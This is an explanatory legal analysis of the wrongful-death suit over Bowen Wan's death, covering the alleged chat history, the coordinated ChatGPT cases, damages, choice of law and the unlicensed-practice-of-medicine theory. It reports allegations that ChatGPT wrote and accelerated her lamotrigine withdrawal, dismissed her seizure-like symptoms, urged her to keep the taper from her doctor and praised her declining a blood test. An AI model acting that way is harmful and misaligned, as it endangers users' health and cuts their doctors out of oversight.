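# The legal claims in the Wan family's wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

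## Bowen Wan's death and the lawsuit her parents filed

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died in February 2026, about four weeks after she began reducing her seizure medicine, lamotrigine. On October 27, 2026, her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's withdrawal from the drug, guided her through it and advised her to keep it from a doctor, and that the withdrawal contributed to her death. No court has ruled on these allegations.

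Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the complaint and Wan's chat history. The complaint, which sets out the plaintiffs' side, runs to 98 pages, according to 凤凰网's *31岁华人女工程师停药后死亡，家属指控ChatGPT指导减药并起诉OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report. New York Times reporters went through more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, as Colliander noted in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid. The chat history is better evidence than the complaint of what Wan and ChatGPT wrote to each other, but the public sees only extracts chosen by reporters and lawyers, and the messages can't prove how much medication she took on a given day. The medical examiner of King County, which includes Seattle, determined the official cause of death.

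### Before the taper

Wan came from Jiangsu province in China and was her parents' only child. She learned at 14 that she had epilepsy. Colliander writes that lamotrigine had reduced her seizures to a few a month but had not stopped them, and both sides will be able to use that fact when they argue about why she died. Her epilepsy specialist at UW Medicine in Seattle, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that it would have been malpractice to take her off a medicine that was plainly helping.

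Wan started using ChatGPT in 2023. By 2025 she and the chatbot were exchanging more than 1,500 messages in an average week, and she had come to think of it as a friend. 凤凰网 took those details from the website Futurism's account of the New York Times analysis. According to Colliander, the newspaper also found that ChatGPT had been helping Wan get around her doctors long before she died. If so, the advice she received in January 2026 continued a pattern, which would make it harder for OpenAI to present that advice as an isolated bad answer.

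In November 2025 Amazon, where Wan worked on machine learning, told her it was eliminating her role. She had limited time to find another employer if she wanted to keep working and living in the United States. According to the complaint, she worried that lamotrigine was affecting her speech, and she wanted to be more fluent in job interviews. Her parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged this concern by linking a lower dose to better fluency and better interviews, and that it gave her high hopes of both.

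### From January 16 to February 14

The taper at the centre of the suit, a stepwise reduction in Wan's dose of lamotrigine, began on January 16, 2026. The parents allege that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model Wan was using, produced a schedule that took her from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). That schedule would have ended around February 10, but the parents also allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions.

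According to the complaint, no doctor had recommended any of this. The accounts are less clear about who came up with the plan. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), from a Pittsburgh television station, describes Wan asking ChatGPT for help reducing her dose. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026), from a Seattle station, describes her following a schedule "created with the chatbot". The family's lawyers attribute the plan more directly to ChatGPT. The differences in wording are small, but a jury that sees Wan as a co-author of the plan may assign her part of the blame.

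Within days she was telling ChatGPT about confusion, gaps in time and episodes that resembled her earlier seizures, according to the chat logs. ChatGPT explained the symptoms as her brain readjusting. The New York Times counted at least 158 times that she expressed worry about the taper. On one of those occasions, ChatGPT replied that she had no reason at all to be concerned. If all 158 fall between January 16 and her last message on February 11, she raised a worry about six times a day.

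ChatGPT occasionally urged Wan to consult and trust her doctors, but most of its replies gave no such advice, according to WPXI's summary of the newspaper's findings. OpenAI can point to the times Wan received the right advice and carried on regardless. Her parents can reply that ChatGPT was evidently able to give that advice, but reassured her instead on most of the occasions when she needed it.

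Wan had a doctor's appointment on January 29, the fourteenth day of the taper and a little past the middle of the original schedule. Her parents allege that ChatGPT advised her beforehand not to mention the taper. The doctor wanted a blood test to measure her lamotrigine level, but she declined it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then praised her decision and acknowledged that the test might have revealed an unstable level of the drug.

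This appointment may be the most important event in the complaint. The physician asked for the one test that would have revealed the taper, but Wan declined it. With the result, the doctor could have questioned her about the dose and perhaps restarted the medicine two weeks before she died. OpenAI's lawyers will probably emphasize her refusal.

In her last message, on February 11, she asked ChatGPT about the pain in her head, and it answered that the pain was not dangerous. She died on or about February 12, according to the complaint. On February 14, a friend whom the family had asked to check on her found her in her apartment. The medical examiner determined that the cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her lamotrigine level was well below the laboratory's normal range, according to the complaint.

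OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day between her death and its discovery.

### The parties and their claims

Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu are suing through the Schenk Law Firm. An encyclopedia-style entry, *The Schenk Law Firm, LLP*, describes it as a San Diego firm founded in February 2025 whose practice areas include AI litigation. Benjamin Schenk, a co-founder who has spoken for the family, argued in the firm's press release that ChatGPT had practised medicine by diagnosing Wan, writing out her taper dose by dose and adjusting it when she had seizures. Elsewhere he put more emphasis on the model's manner, saying it used what people told it to come across as "a comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide".

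The defendants are OpenAI, three related companies and Altman personally, according to Colliander. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that Paul Hebert, who runs a group called the AI Recovery Collective, named OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Group PBC and Altman when he sued over psychological harm in May 2026. The Wan family is probably suing the same four companies.

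The complaint contains eight causes of action, or legal grounds for suing, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. The suit's most unusual allegation is that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Law360 put this allegation first in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The family also criticises the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave, for being stricter about protecting copyrighted text than about preventing medical advice. They seek money, including punitive damages, and court-ordered changes to how ChatGPT handles medical questions.

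A defendant in OpenAI's position often first files a demurrer, a motion arguing that a claim fails even if every alleged fact is true. In ruling on it, the judge would assume the parents' account of the messages, the appointment and the taper is accurate and decide only whether California law gives them a remedy. Arguments over whether Wan followed the schedule, or would have stopped her medicine anyway, come later.

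### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the New York Times that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. The company said its newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. In a separate statement to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication for American hospitals, a spokesperson again called the case heartbreaking and expressed concern for everyone affected. The spokesperson also said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that OpenAI is working with clinicians to improve its responses in sensitive situations.

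As reported, these statements do not dispute the messages or address whether the taper killed her. This should not count as an admission, because companies facing a lawsuit usually save such points for their court filings.

The remark about an older version is accurate, but it helps OpenAI little. GPT-4o was still part of ChatGPT throughout the taper, so OpenAI was offering it when Wan relied on it. Its retirement matters more to the changes the parents are asking for, because a judge may hesitate to order repairs to a model that the company has already withdrawn. The parents would have to show that its successors still give this kind of advice. The other remark, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, looks like the start of a defence that OpenAI had told users this and Wan chose to disregard it.

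### The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

By October 28, the day after Wan's parents filed their suit, Colliander was reporting that it had joined the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. Coordination is a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from different courts before one judge. The group's official name is ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

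In November 2025, lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Lanier Law Firm asked for eight lawsuits to be coordinated. Five were wrongful-death cases and two involved minors, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The five people who had died were aged 16 to 48. The youngest was Adam Raine, from Orange County, whose suicide had already drawn wide attention. The lawyers argued in their memorandum that the eight cases involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, and that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each. They also pointed out that appeal courts had said very little about injuries from chatbots, so separate judges might well reach conflicting decisions.

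OpenAI and Altman supported the request. Two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. Raine's suit was the oldest of the group, and he probably had the most to lose from a pause.

Judge Stephen M. Murphy heard the arguments on January 30, 2026 and granted the petition. His written ruling, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), is dated February 3 and covers twelve cases: the original eight and four added while the petition was pending. Five came from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. The Daily Journal had reported thirteen in *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The extra case is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's suit, which the petitioners had also listed. According to a footnote in the order, Murphy left it out because he had seen no evidence that they had given proper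 notice of it. He said they could raise it again with the next judge.

Murphy's task was to decide whether the cases belonged together, and he left running them to a coordination trial judge, whom the court system would assign later. He found the cases complex, recommended that they be heard in San Francisco, and designated the First Appellate District as the reviewing court. He also stayed all twelve cases until the new judge was assigned. During the stay, lawyers still had to confer in good faith about outstanding requests for evidence, but they could not file motions over those requests or bring further challenges to the pleadings, such as demurrers. OpenAI had scheduled its own motion for a stay for February 19, and Murphy struck it from the calendar because his order had made it unnecessary.

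The February ruling decided only where the twelve cases would be heard. Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT counts as a product under California law, whether GPT-4o was defective, or whether OpenAI owed its users a duty of care. The Tech Justice Law Project, which had asked for the order, called it a significant procedural development in its *Case Update*.

The group has kept growing. Hebert filed his suit on May 6, 2026 as a case related to the proceeding. He wrote the 54-page complaint himself after several of the firms already representing other plaintiffs declined to take his case, according to Tech Observer. The Wan suit followed in October.

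Coordinated cases keep their own facts and plaintiffs but share a judge, whose view on a common question in one case is likely to govern the rest. If OpenAI persuades the court in an older case that a chatbot's answers are not a product, the Wan family's product claims will be at risk before anyone has argued about lamotrigine. A ruling against OpenAI on that question would help the family, who may also gain from evidence that other plaintiffs' lawyers obtain about the design and testing of GPT-4o.

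Wan's parents are suing over the dose of a drug, whereas the twelve original suits concern psychological harm. The plaintiffs in those suits allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and supplied information about self-harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Wan case involves the same model and defendants, but her parents will also need neurologists and toxicologists to explain what happens when a person with epilepsy stops taking lamotrigine.

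## The eight claims and what the family could recover

Press reports identify only some of the complaint's eight causes of action and don't give their order. Colliander gives the fullest list: negligence through the unlawful practice of medicine and of psychology under California law, product liability, failure to warn, and wrongful death. That makes four claims, or five if the parents plead medicine and psychology separately.

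Other suits against OpenAI hint at what the eight claims may be. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by Adam Raine's parents, has seven. Two allege a design defect and two allege a failure to warn, with one of each pair based on strict liability (which needs no proof of carelessness) and the other on negligence. The remaining three are a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful-death claim and a survival claim, which carries on a case the dead person could have brought. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), over the death of Alice Carrier, has the same seven claims.

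But the claims vary from suit to suit. Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI*, brought by a man who survived a suicide attempt, adds a negligence claim based on the state's business code and another for "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a protective role and performing it carelessly. An earlier overdose suit, closer in subject to the Wan case, includes a claim under a state law that bars AI from giving medical advice that appears to come from a licensed person, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. The Wan family's unreported claims could include any of these, but assuming so would be guesswork.

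The table covers only the claims confirmed in reports. Under California's usual test of causation, conduct is a "substantial factor" if it contributed more than trivially to the harm. Reports list the defendants but not which claims each one faces, so the last column shows who can generally be sued under each type of claim.

| Confirmed claim | What the parents must prove | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
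| Negligence through unlawful practice of medicine and of psychology | A defendant broke a licensing law, the violation was a substantial factor in harming Wan, and the law exists to protect people like her from that kind of harm | Companies or people who broke the law or took part in breaking it |
| Product liability | ChatGPT is a product, it was defective when OpenAI supplied it, Wan used it in a foreseeable way, and the defect was a substantial factor in her harm | Companies that made or supplied the product |
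| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or could have known of the risk, ordinary users would not have recognised it, and the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the harm | Companies that made or supplied the product, and anyone else who had a duty to warn |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act or neglect caused Wan's death, and her parents suffered losses that the law compensates | Anyone legally responsible for that act or neglect |

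For each of these claims, the parents have to show that their account is more likely true than not. The wrongful-death claim can't succeed alone because it needs a wrongful act, which the other claims supply. If the judge threw out every negligence and product liability theory, the wrongful-death claim would fail too.

The corporate defendants may also argue over which of them is responsible for what. Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Lines* describes OpenAI Foundation as the parent body that sets the safety mission, OpenAI Group PBC as the business that built and sold GPT-4o, and OpenAI Holdings as the owner of the technology. A company that only holds intellectual property can more easily argue that it supplied nothing to Wan.

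### The parents' losses and their daughter's

California law distinguishes the survivors' losses from the harm the person suffered before dying. The *Raine* and *Carrier* complaints both reflect this distinction on their first page, where the plaintiffs sue "individually" and as successors in interest to the person who died.

Section 377.60 of the Code of Civil Procedure governs the survivors' own claim, for wrongful death. A spouse or domestic partner and children have the first right to sue. If there are no children or other descendants, the right extends to whoever would inherit if there were no will. Reports mention no husband, partner or child, so Wan's parents should qualify.

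The family could recover the financial support, gifts and household help she would have given them, along with funeral costs. They could also recover for the loss of her love, companionship and moral support. These have no market price, so the jury would have to decide what they were worth. California does not compensate relatives for their grief, and a judge would tell the jury to leave it out.

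The financial loss would be measured by the part of Wan's income that would probably have reached her parents, not by her full salary as a software engineer. OpenAI could ask for records of past support and point out that she was about to lose her job. The parents could answer that she was 31, worked in machine learning and was their only child, so they could reasonably have expected her help in their old age.

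The survival claim, governed by section 377.30, belongs to the dead person's estate, and the estate's representative brings it. If there is no representative, the successor in interest can sue after filing a sworn statement of their right to do so. The parents' demand for punitive damages strongly suggests that they are suing on their daughter's behalf as well as their own, because in a case like this California allows those damages only on a survival claim.

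A survival claim covers losses between the injury and the death, such as medical bills and missed wages. For decades it excluded the dead person's pain and suffering, so a defendant could owe less if the victim died before trial. In 2021 the state legislature passed a temporary exception, under section 377.34, which took effect at the start of 2022 and covered suits filed before January 1, 2026. Senate Bill 29 later extended the deadline to January 1, 2030. The Wan suit, filed in October 2026, would have missed the original deadline.

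The extension could matter a great deal. Lawyers may be unable to show what Wan felt at the end, because sudden unexpected death in epilepsy often happens without a witness. But for about three weeks she described confusion, lost time, apparent seizures and head pain to ChatGPT, leaving a more detailed record than most injured people do. Her parents would still have to connect those symptoms to the taper, since she was already having a few seizures a month on her full dose.

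Describing ChatGPT's conduct as medical practice should not give OpenAI the protections doctors have. California caps damages for non-financial losses in malpractice suits, at $650,000 for a death in 2026, but the cap applies to licensed healthcare providers, and OpenAI is not one. OpenAI could also hardly claim the cap while denying that ChatGPT practised medicine.

### What punitive damages would require

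Punitive damages punish a defendant and are awarded in addition to compensation. To recover them under section 3294 of the Civil Code, the parents would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than their other claims require.

Malice means either intending to injure someone or engaging in "despicable conduct" with a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Oppression means despicable conduct that subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud means intentionally lying about or concealing an important fact in order to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise injure them. Nobody has reported an allegation that OpenAI wanted to hurt Wan, so the parents would most likely argue conscious disregard. Even serious carelessness would not be enough. They would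 need to show that someone knew the probable danger and deliberately failed to act.

Punitive damages would have to rest on a person's conduct, because a chatbot has no state of mind that a court could call malicious. For a corporation to be liable for them, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed the malicious, oppressive or fraudulent act, authorised it, or approved it afterwards. The corporation can also be liable if one of those people knew in advance that an employee was unfit and consciously disregarded the danger. The California Supreme Court held in *White v. Ultramar* (1999) that a managing agent is someone with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. A senior executive who read a warning in test results and released the model anyway would probably count, but an engineer who missed the warning probably would not.

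According to EconoTimes, the parents allege that OpenAI put engagement and user growth ahead of safeguards. That gives them a theory of conscious disregard, but pursuing growth is weak proof by itself because most companies do it. Internal evidence that executives knew GPT-4o was guiding people off prescribed medicines and left the model in place would be far stronger. The same standard applies to Altman personally, but if he acted with malice himself, the parents would not need to show that he approved anyone else's conduct.

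*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) shows the effect of limiting punitive damages to survival claims. The case arose from a fire in a Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel tank. Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger who survived with severe burns, kept $3.5 million in punitive damages on appeal. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and the appeal court held that her heirs could not seek punitive damages in their wrongful-death action. California makes an exception when the defendant has been convicted of a felony for the killing, but no one has reported criminal charges over Wan's death.

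Any punitive damages the family won would be limited by the size of their compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A jury may consider a defendant's wealth, but OpenAI's wealth would not justify an award far out of proportion to the harm.

### Washington law or California law

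Wan lived and died in Seattle. Washington courts have refused punitive damages since 1891 unless a statute expressly allows them, so OpenAI has good reason to ask the court to apply Washington law on this point.

A California judge starts from California law, and the side that wants another state's rule has to ask for it and justify it. The judge then asks three questions, which the California Supreme Court set out in cases including *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). Do the two states' laws differ on the particular issue? If so, does each state have a real interest in applying its own rule to these facts? If both do, which state's policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied? Because the judge takes each issue separately, one lawsuit can be decided under the laws of two states.

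California allows punitive damages and Washington does not. California's interest is in deterring dangerous conduct by companies that operate there. Tech Justice Law alleges in *Lines* that the OpenAI companies have their main places of business in San Francisco and that Altman lives in California. If people in San Francisco made the decisions about GPT-4o's safeguards, California has a strong interest in regulating those decisions. Washington's rule protects defendants from penalties beyond compensation, but OpenAI is not a Washington company.

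Washington's courts have accepted much the same reasoning. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a heart monitor with a software fault burned a patient's heart during surgery in Washington. The state's court of appeals applied California law and upheld punitive damages because the manufacturer was in California and had made the relevant decisions there. The Wan suit closely resembles that case, since it involves a San Francisco software company and a user in Seattle. The resemblance weakens any argument that a punitive award would conflict with Washington's public policy.

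OpenAI's best authority is probably *McCann*. The plaintiff had worked around a boiler in Oklahoma and later moved to California, where he sued over asbestos exposure. Oklahoma law barred the claim because too much time had passed since the boiler's installation. The California Supreme Court applied the Oklahoma rule, even though the defendant came from another state, because Oklahoma had an interest in the liability of outside companies that did business there. OpenAI can argue that Washington has the same interest, since Wan received and followed the advice there. But California's main connection to *McCann* was that the plaintiff had moved there, whereas the defendants in the Wan case work in California, so California law will probably govern punitive damages.

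OpenAI's terms of use also support applying California law, because they include a clause choosing it. But that clause refers to the terms themselves, so a judge may decide that it doesn't cover injury claims, especially those of parents who never agreed to it.

The same analysis could hurt the family on the licensing claim. Colliander reports that they rely on California's rules for medicine and psychology. States normally regulate treatment where the patient is, so OpenAI could argue that Washington decides who may practise medicine on someone in Seattle. The parents would have to answer that the relevant conduct happened in California, or plead a violation of Washington law as well. Their best reply is that California regulates what its companies do, which also supports their claim for punitive damages.

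Washington law might allow the parents more compensation. In a survival claim, it can let the estate recover what the dead person would have earned and saved over a normal lifespan, while California counts lost wages only up to death. The difference could be large for a 31-year-old engineer. The parents could in principle ask the court to apply Washington's rule on lost earnings and California's on punitive damages, though a judge may be wary of letting them combine the most generous parts of both.

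Chinese law could also become relevant to damages because Law360 describes Wan as a Chinese national, though her nationality matters less than where she lived and where her parents live now. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a Mexican family sued Californian defendants, and the California Supreme Court refused to apply Mexico's limit on wrongful-death damages. It reasoned that Mexico had no interest in reducing what its residents could collect from people elsewhere. OpenAI would face the same objection if it asked the court to apply a lower Chinese measure of damages.

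### The changes to ChatGPT

The parents also want a court order changing ChatGPT's medical-advice safeguards. News reports don't give its wording, but according to Colliander, the parents object that the Model Spec lets users override the ban on medical advice but not the copyright rule. This suggests the order could require OpenAI to prevent users from overriding the medical-advice ban, at least for changes to prescription drugs.

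Such an order, called an injunction, governs future conduct and can't compensate anyone for Wan's death. It also needs its own legal basis. In *Raine*, *Carrier* and *Lines*, the obvious basis is the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to obtain injunctions and the return of money but not damages. They must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. If the Wan complaint includes this claim, a paid ChatGPT subscription might meet that requirement, but the reports don't say whether she had one.

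The order would also have to be precise enough to enforce. An order to stop giving medical advice could block an explanation of a drug label or a reminder not to miss a dose. A narrower rule, such as one against writing withdrawal schedules for anti-seizure drugs without a prescriber's involvement, would be easier to test and harder for OpenAI to call unreasonable.

Other plaintiffs are also asking for changes. Michael Lines wants a court order requiring "reasonable safeguards" to protect other users. A judge handling the coordinated cases would have good reason to consider such requests together, because OpenAI could not easily run ChatGPT under conflicting court orders.

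## Whether ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence

Wan's parents argue that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence and that OpenAI, which had no medical licence, is responsible for what its product did. California allows only licensed people to diagnose illness, treat it or prescribe for it. The parents allege that ChatGPT did these things when it explained what Wan's symptoms meant, wrote her a dose-by-dose schedule and adjusted it when she had seizures. California also presumes that people were negligent if they broke a safety law and so caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. The parents argue that a jury should therefore presume OpenAI was negligent unless OpenAI proves otherwise.

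The presumption would help the parents because nobody has settled what a reasonably careful chatbot company does when a user asks about her medicine. Without it, they would have to establish that standard themselves, probably with each side calling its own experts.

### What the licensing laws forbid

Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to practise "any system or mode of treating the sick or afflicted" without a licence. It also forbids unlicensed people to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any physical or mental condition. A conviction can bring a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both. The parents can rely on the law without a conviction, because the usual civil standard of proof applies.

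Section 2038 defines diagnosis broadly, to include trying to establish "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" whether someone has a disorder, even if the service is free. ChatGPT's explanation that Wan's symptoms came from her brain readjusting looks like a diagnosis. Prescribing is harder to show, because Wan already had her pills and ChatGPT could not order more. But treatment is a separate ground, and managing a patient's dose fits it fairly well.

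A less familiar part of the code may help the family more. In 2002 California allowed unlicensed people to practise alternative medicine, provided that they tell clients in writing that they aren't licensed doctors. Section 2053.5 denies this exemption to anyone who recommends stopping a drug that a licensed practitioner prescribed. OpenAI probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption anyway, but the exclusion suggests that the legislature considered this advice dangerous even when the client knows the adviser has no licence. That weakens the reply that Wan knew she was talking to a chatbot.

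OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT recommended nothing and only helped Wan carry out her own decision, since in WPXI's account she asked for the help herself. Her parents allege that ChatGPT persuaded her to make that decision. The messages from before January 16 should show who first raised the idea of stopping.

The claim about psychology is weaker. Section 2903 forbids unlicensed people to offer services that apply psychological principles to understanding, predicting or influencing behaviour, including counselling and psychotherapy. Earlier plaintiffs used a similar theory under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy by using clinical empathy and open-ended prompts to change users' feelings and behaviour, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). In Wan's case, the published extracts mostly concern a drug and its effects. ChatGPT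 also reassured her repeatedly, and she thought of it as a friend, but reassurance is common between friends. Her parents would also have to explain why a death from epilepsy is the kind of harm the psychology law exists to prevent.

### Whether a company can practise through software

OpenAI has already argued about unlicensed practice in a case involving legal advice. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. Nippon alleges that her lawyer told her she couldn't, that ChatGPT agreed when she asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that she then dismissed him. With the chatbot's help, she allegedly brought two lawsuits containing more than 60 filings, one of which cited a case that didn't exist. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) includes claims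 for interfering with the settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit in May 2026. It argued that a chatbot isn't a person and has no legal expertise to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. OpenAI would probably make a similar argument about medicine, that a competent adult may stop taking her medicine and no law forbids her to look up how to do it.

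Nippon replied that it was suing OpenAI and that a company is responsible for its tools. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out a tension between OpenAI's praise for ChatGPT's help with legal work and its description of ChatGPT as a text predictor that can't give legal advice. He adds that an unlicensed friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. The case was still pending in early October 2026.

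A ruling for OpenAI in Chicago wouldn't settle the question in California. The Illinois laws on legal practice refer to a "person", and Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* says the core question is whether that word covers a company whose software gives advice. Illinois also has a 1917 law aimed specifically at corporations that provide legal services, but Kalish says Nippon didn't rely on it. California's medical licensing law defines "person" to include corporations, although only human beings can get a licence. In *People v. Pacific Health Corporation* (1938), the California Supreme Court held that a company practised medicine unlawfully by selling the services of doctors it paid.

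*Pacific Health* involved human doctors, so it doesn't settle the point about software. A closer case is *In re Reynoso* (2007), in which a man had used a website that prepared bankruptcy papers from his answers and chose which property he could shield from creditors. The federal appeals court for the western states, applying California law, held that the site's operator had practised law without a licence by giving "personalized—albeit automated—counsel". The court also relied on the site's claims of expertise. OpenAI disclaims professional expertise, so it can distinguish the case on that ground, but it would struggle to argue that automation alone exempts a company from the licensing laws.

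Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has prevented a company that developed an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't argue that ChatGPT practised medicine on its own, though it may still argue that nobody practised medicine at all.

### A drug label, a dosing table and a personal schedule

Courts have tended to separate general information from advice to an individual, because pharmacists' leaflets and medical textbooks would be illegal if every statement about a drug counted as practising medicine. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a US Supreme Court case about investment newsletters, Justice Byron White wrote that someone practises a profession when he "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client's circumstances. His opinion was a concurrence, so it doesn't bind other courts,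 but they have often borrowed the distinction.

The drug label is the easiest case. Lamotrigine's American label recommends reducing the dose by about half each week over at least two weeks, unless safety requires a faster withdrawal, and warns that stopping the drug may bring more frequent seizures. Publishing this isn't practising medicine, because the manufacturer knows nothing about the individual reader and the label leaves the decision to stop with the doctor and patient.

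A website might present the same advice in a table, with a row for people taking 400 milligrams a day and a column for each week. Wan could have followed her row. The calculated doses would look like a personal plan, but whoever wrote the table would not have considered her seizures or her reasons for stopping. Most courts would probably treat the page as information. A calculator that asked about symptoms before giving a dose would be harder to classify.

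ChatGPT allegedly wrote Wan a withdrawal schedule that started from her own dose, interpreted the symptoms she reported, changed the plan in response, and advised her on what to tell her doctor. These are decisions that a doctor supervising a withdrawal would make, and ChatGPT allegedly made them for weeks. If there is a meaningful distinction between information and individual advice, this was individual advice.

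OpenAI could reasonably reply that ChatGPT may have done little more than rearrange published guidance, since the original schedule lasted about 25 days, longer than the label's two-week minimum. But the label is written for cases where someone qualified has decided the patient should stop and is monitoring the effects. The parents' complaint is mainly about that decision and monitoring, and they also allege that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions.

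OpenAI's own usage policies, revised on October 29, 2025, draw a similar line. They prohibit using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The parents can use this to show that OpenAI recognised the difference between information and tailored advice 11 weeks before the taper began. OpenAI can answer that the rule was for users and that Wan broke it.

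The families behind the Nelson overdose suit and the pastor Scott Winters, whose case involves a blood clot, also accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* discusses Winters' suit and places the legal risk at the point where a tool moves from supporting people with information to making clinical decisions. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to the suit by saying that ChatGPT isn't designed to stand in for a health professional (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Because section 2052 concerns what someone did rather than what they intended, this statement helps OpenAI more with users' expectations than with the licensing law.

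### When breaking the law counts as negligence

Lawyers call the presumption that the parents want negligence per se. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four things are true:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity.
2. The violation proximately caused death or injury to a person or property, meaning that the link was close enough for the law to assign responsibility.
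3. The death or injury resulted from the kind of event that the law was designed to prevent.
4. The person who suffered it belonged to the group that the law was adopted to protect.

A jury normally decides the first two, and a judge decides the last two. If the parents establish all four, OpenAI can still rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a reasonably prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. It would probably point to its safety training and to the occasions when ChatGPT recommended a doctor. The parents would answer with their criticism that the Model Spec lets a user switch off the restriction on medical advice.

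The family's claim fits the third and fourth elements reasonably well. Medical licensing exists to protect patients from unskilled treatment, and Wan was the person receiving the advice. Nippon, by contrast, is an insurance company, and ChatGPT helped its opponent, Dela Torre. Kalish quotes an 1841 Illinois ruling that described the limit on who could represent a client as "for his protection against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". On that view, the licensing rule was meant to protect Dela Torre, and Nippon has less claim to that protection.

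The second element is the difficult one, because the violation itself has to cause the harm. New York's highest court addressed this problem in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a woman became paralysed after a chiropractor with no medical licence treated her. The trial judge allowed the jury to infer negligence from his lack of a licence, and she won $10,000. The higher court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that the lack of a licence didn't injure her if he had treated her skilfully, and that if he hadn't, she could prove that directly. Judge Frederick Crane dissented, arguing that the legislature had required a licence to protect people from such injuries.

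Two decisions of the California Supreme Court lend some support to the *Brown* majority, though neither was a negligence suit. In *Magit v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1961), a doctor let foreign-trained physicians without California licences give anaesthetics. The court held that their training did not make this lawful. If skilled people can break the licensing law, a violation doesn't prove a lack of skill. In *People v. Burroughs* (1984), a self-described healer treated a man with leukaemia using lemonade, coloured lights and massage, and the man died of a haemorrhage. The court reversed the healer's murder conviction because the crime of unlicensed practice isn't inherently dangerous to life. The comparison is limited because the court was applying a rule about murder, but OpenAI could fairly cite the decision against treating the missing licence as proof of danger.

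The parents can answer that *Brown* relies on an alternative OpenAI didn't have. A chiropractor could in principle have trained as a doctor, obtained a licence and given the same treatment. ChatGPT can't obtain a licence, so OpenAI could obey section 2052 only by preventing ChatGPT from managing Wan's dose. If it had, ChatGPT wouldn't have given her a schedule or explained her seizures. This connects the harm much more closely to the violation. It doesn't fully answer the New York court's point, because careful advice from ChatGPT would have been just as illegal as careless advice. But it gives a California judge a good reason to treat software differently.

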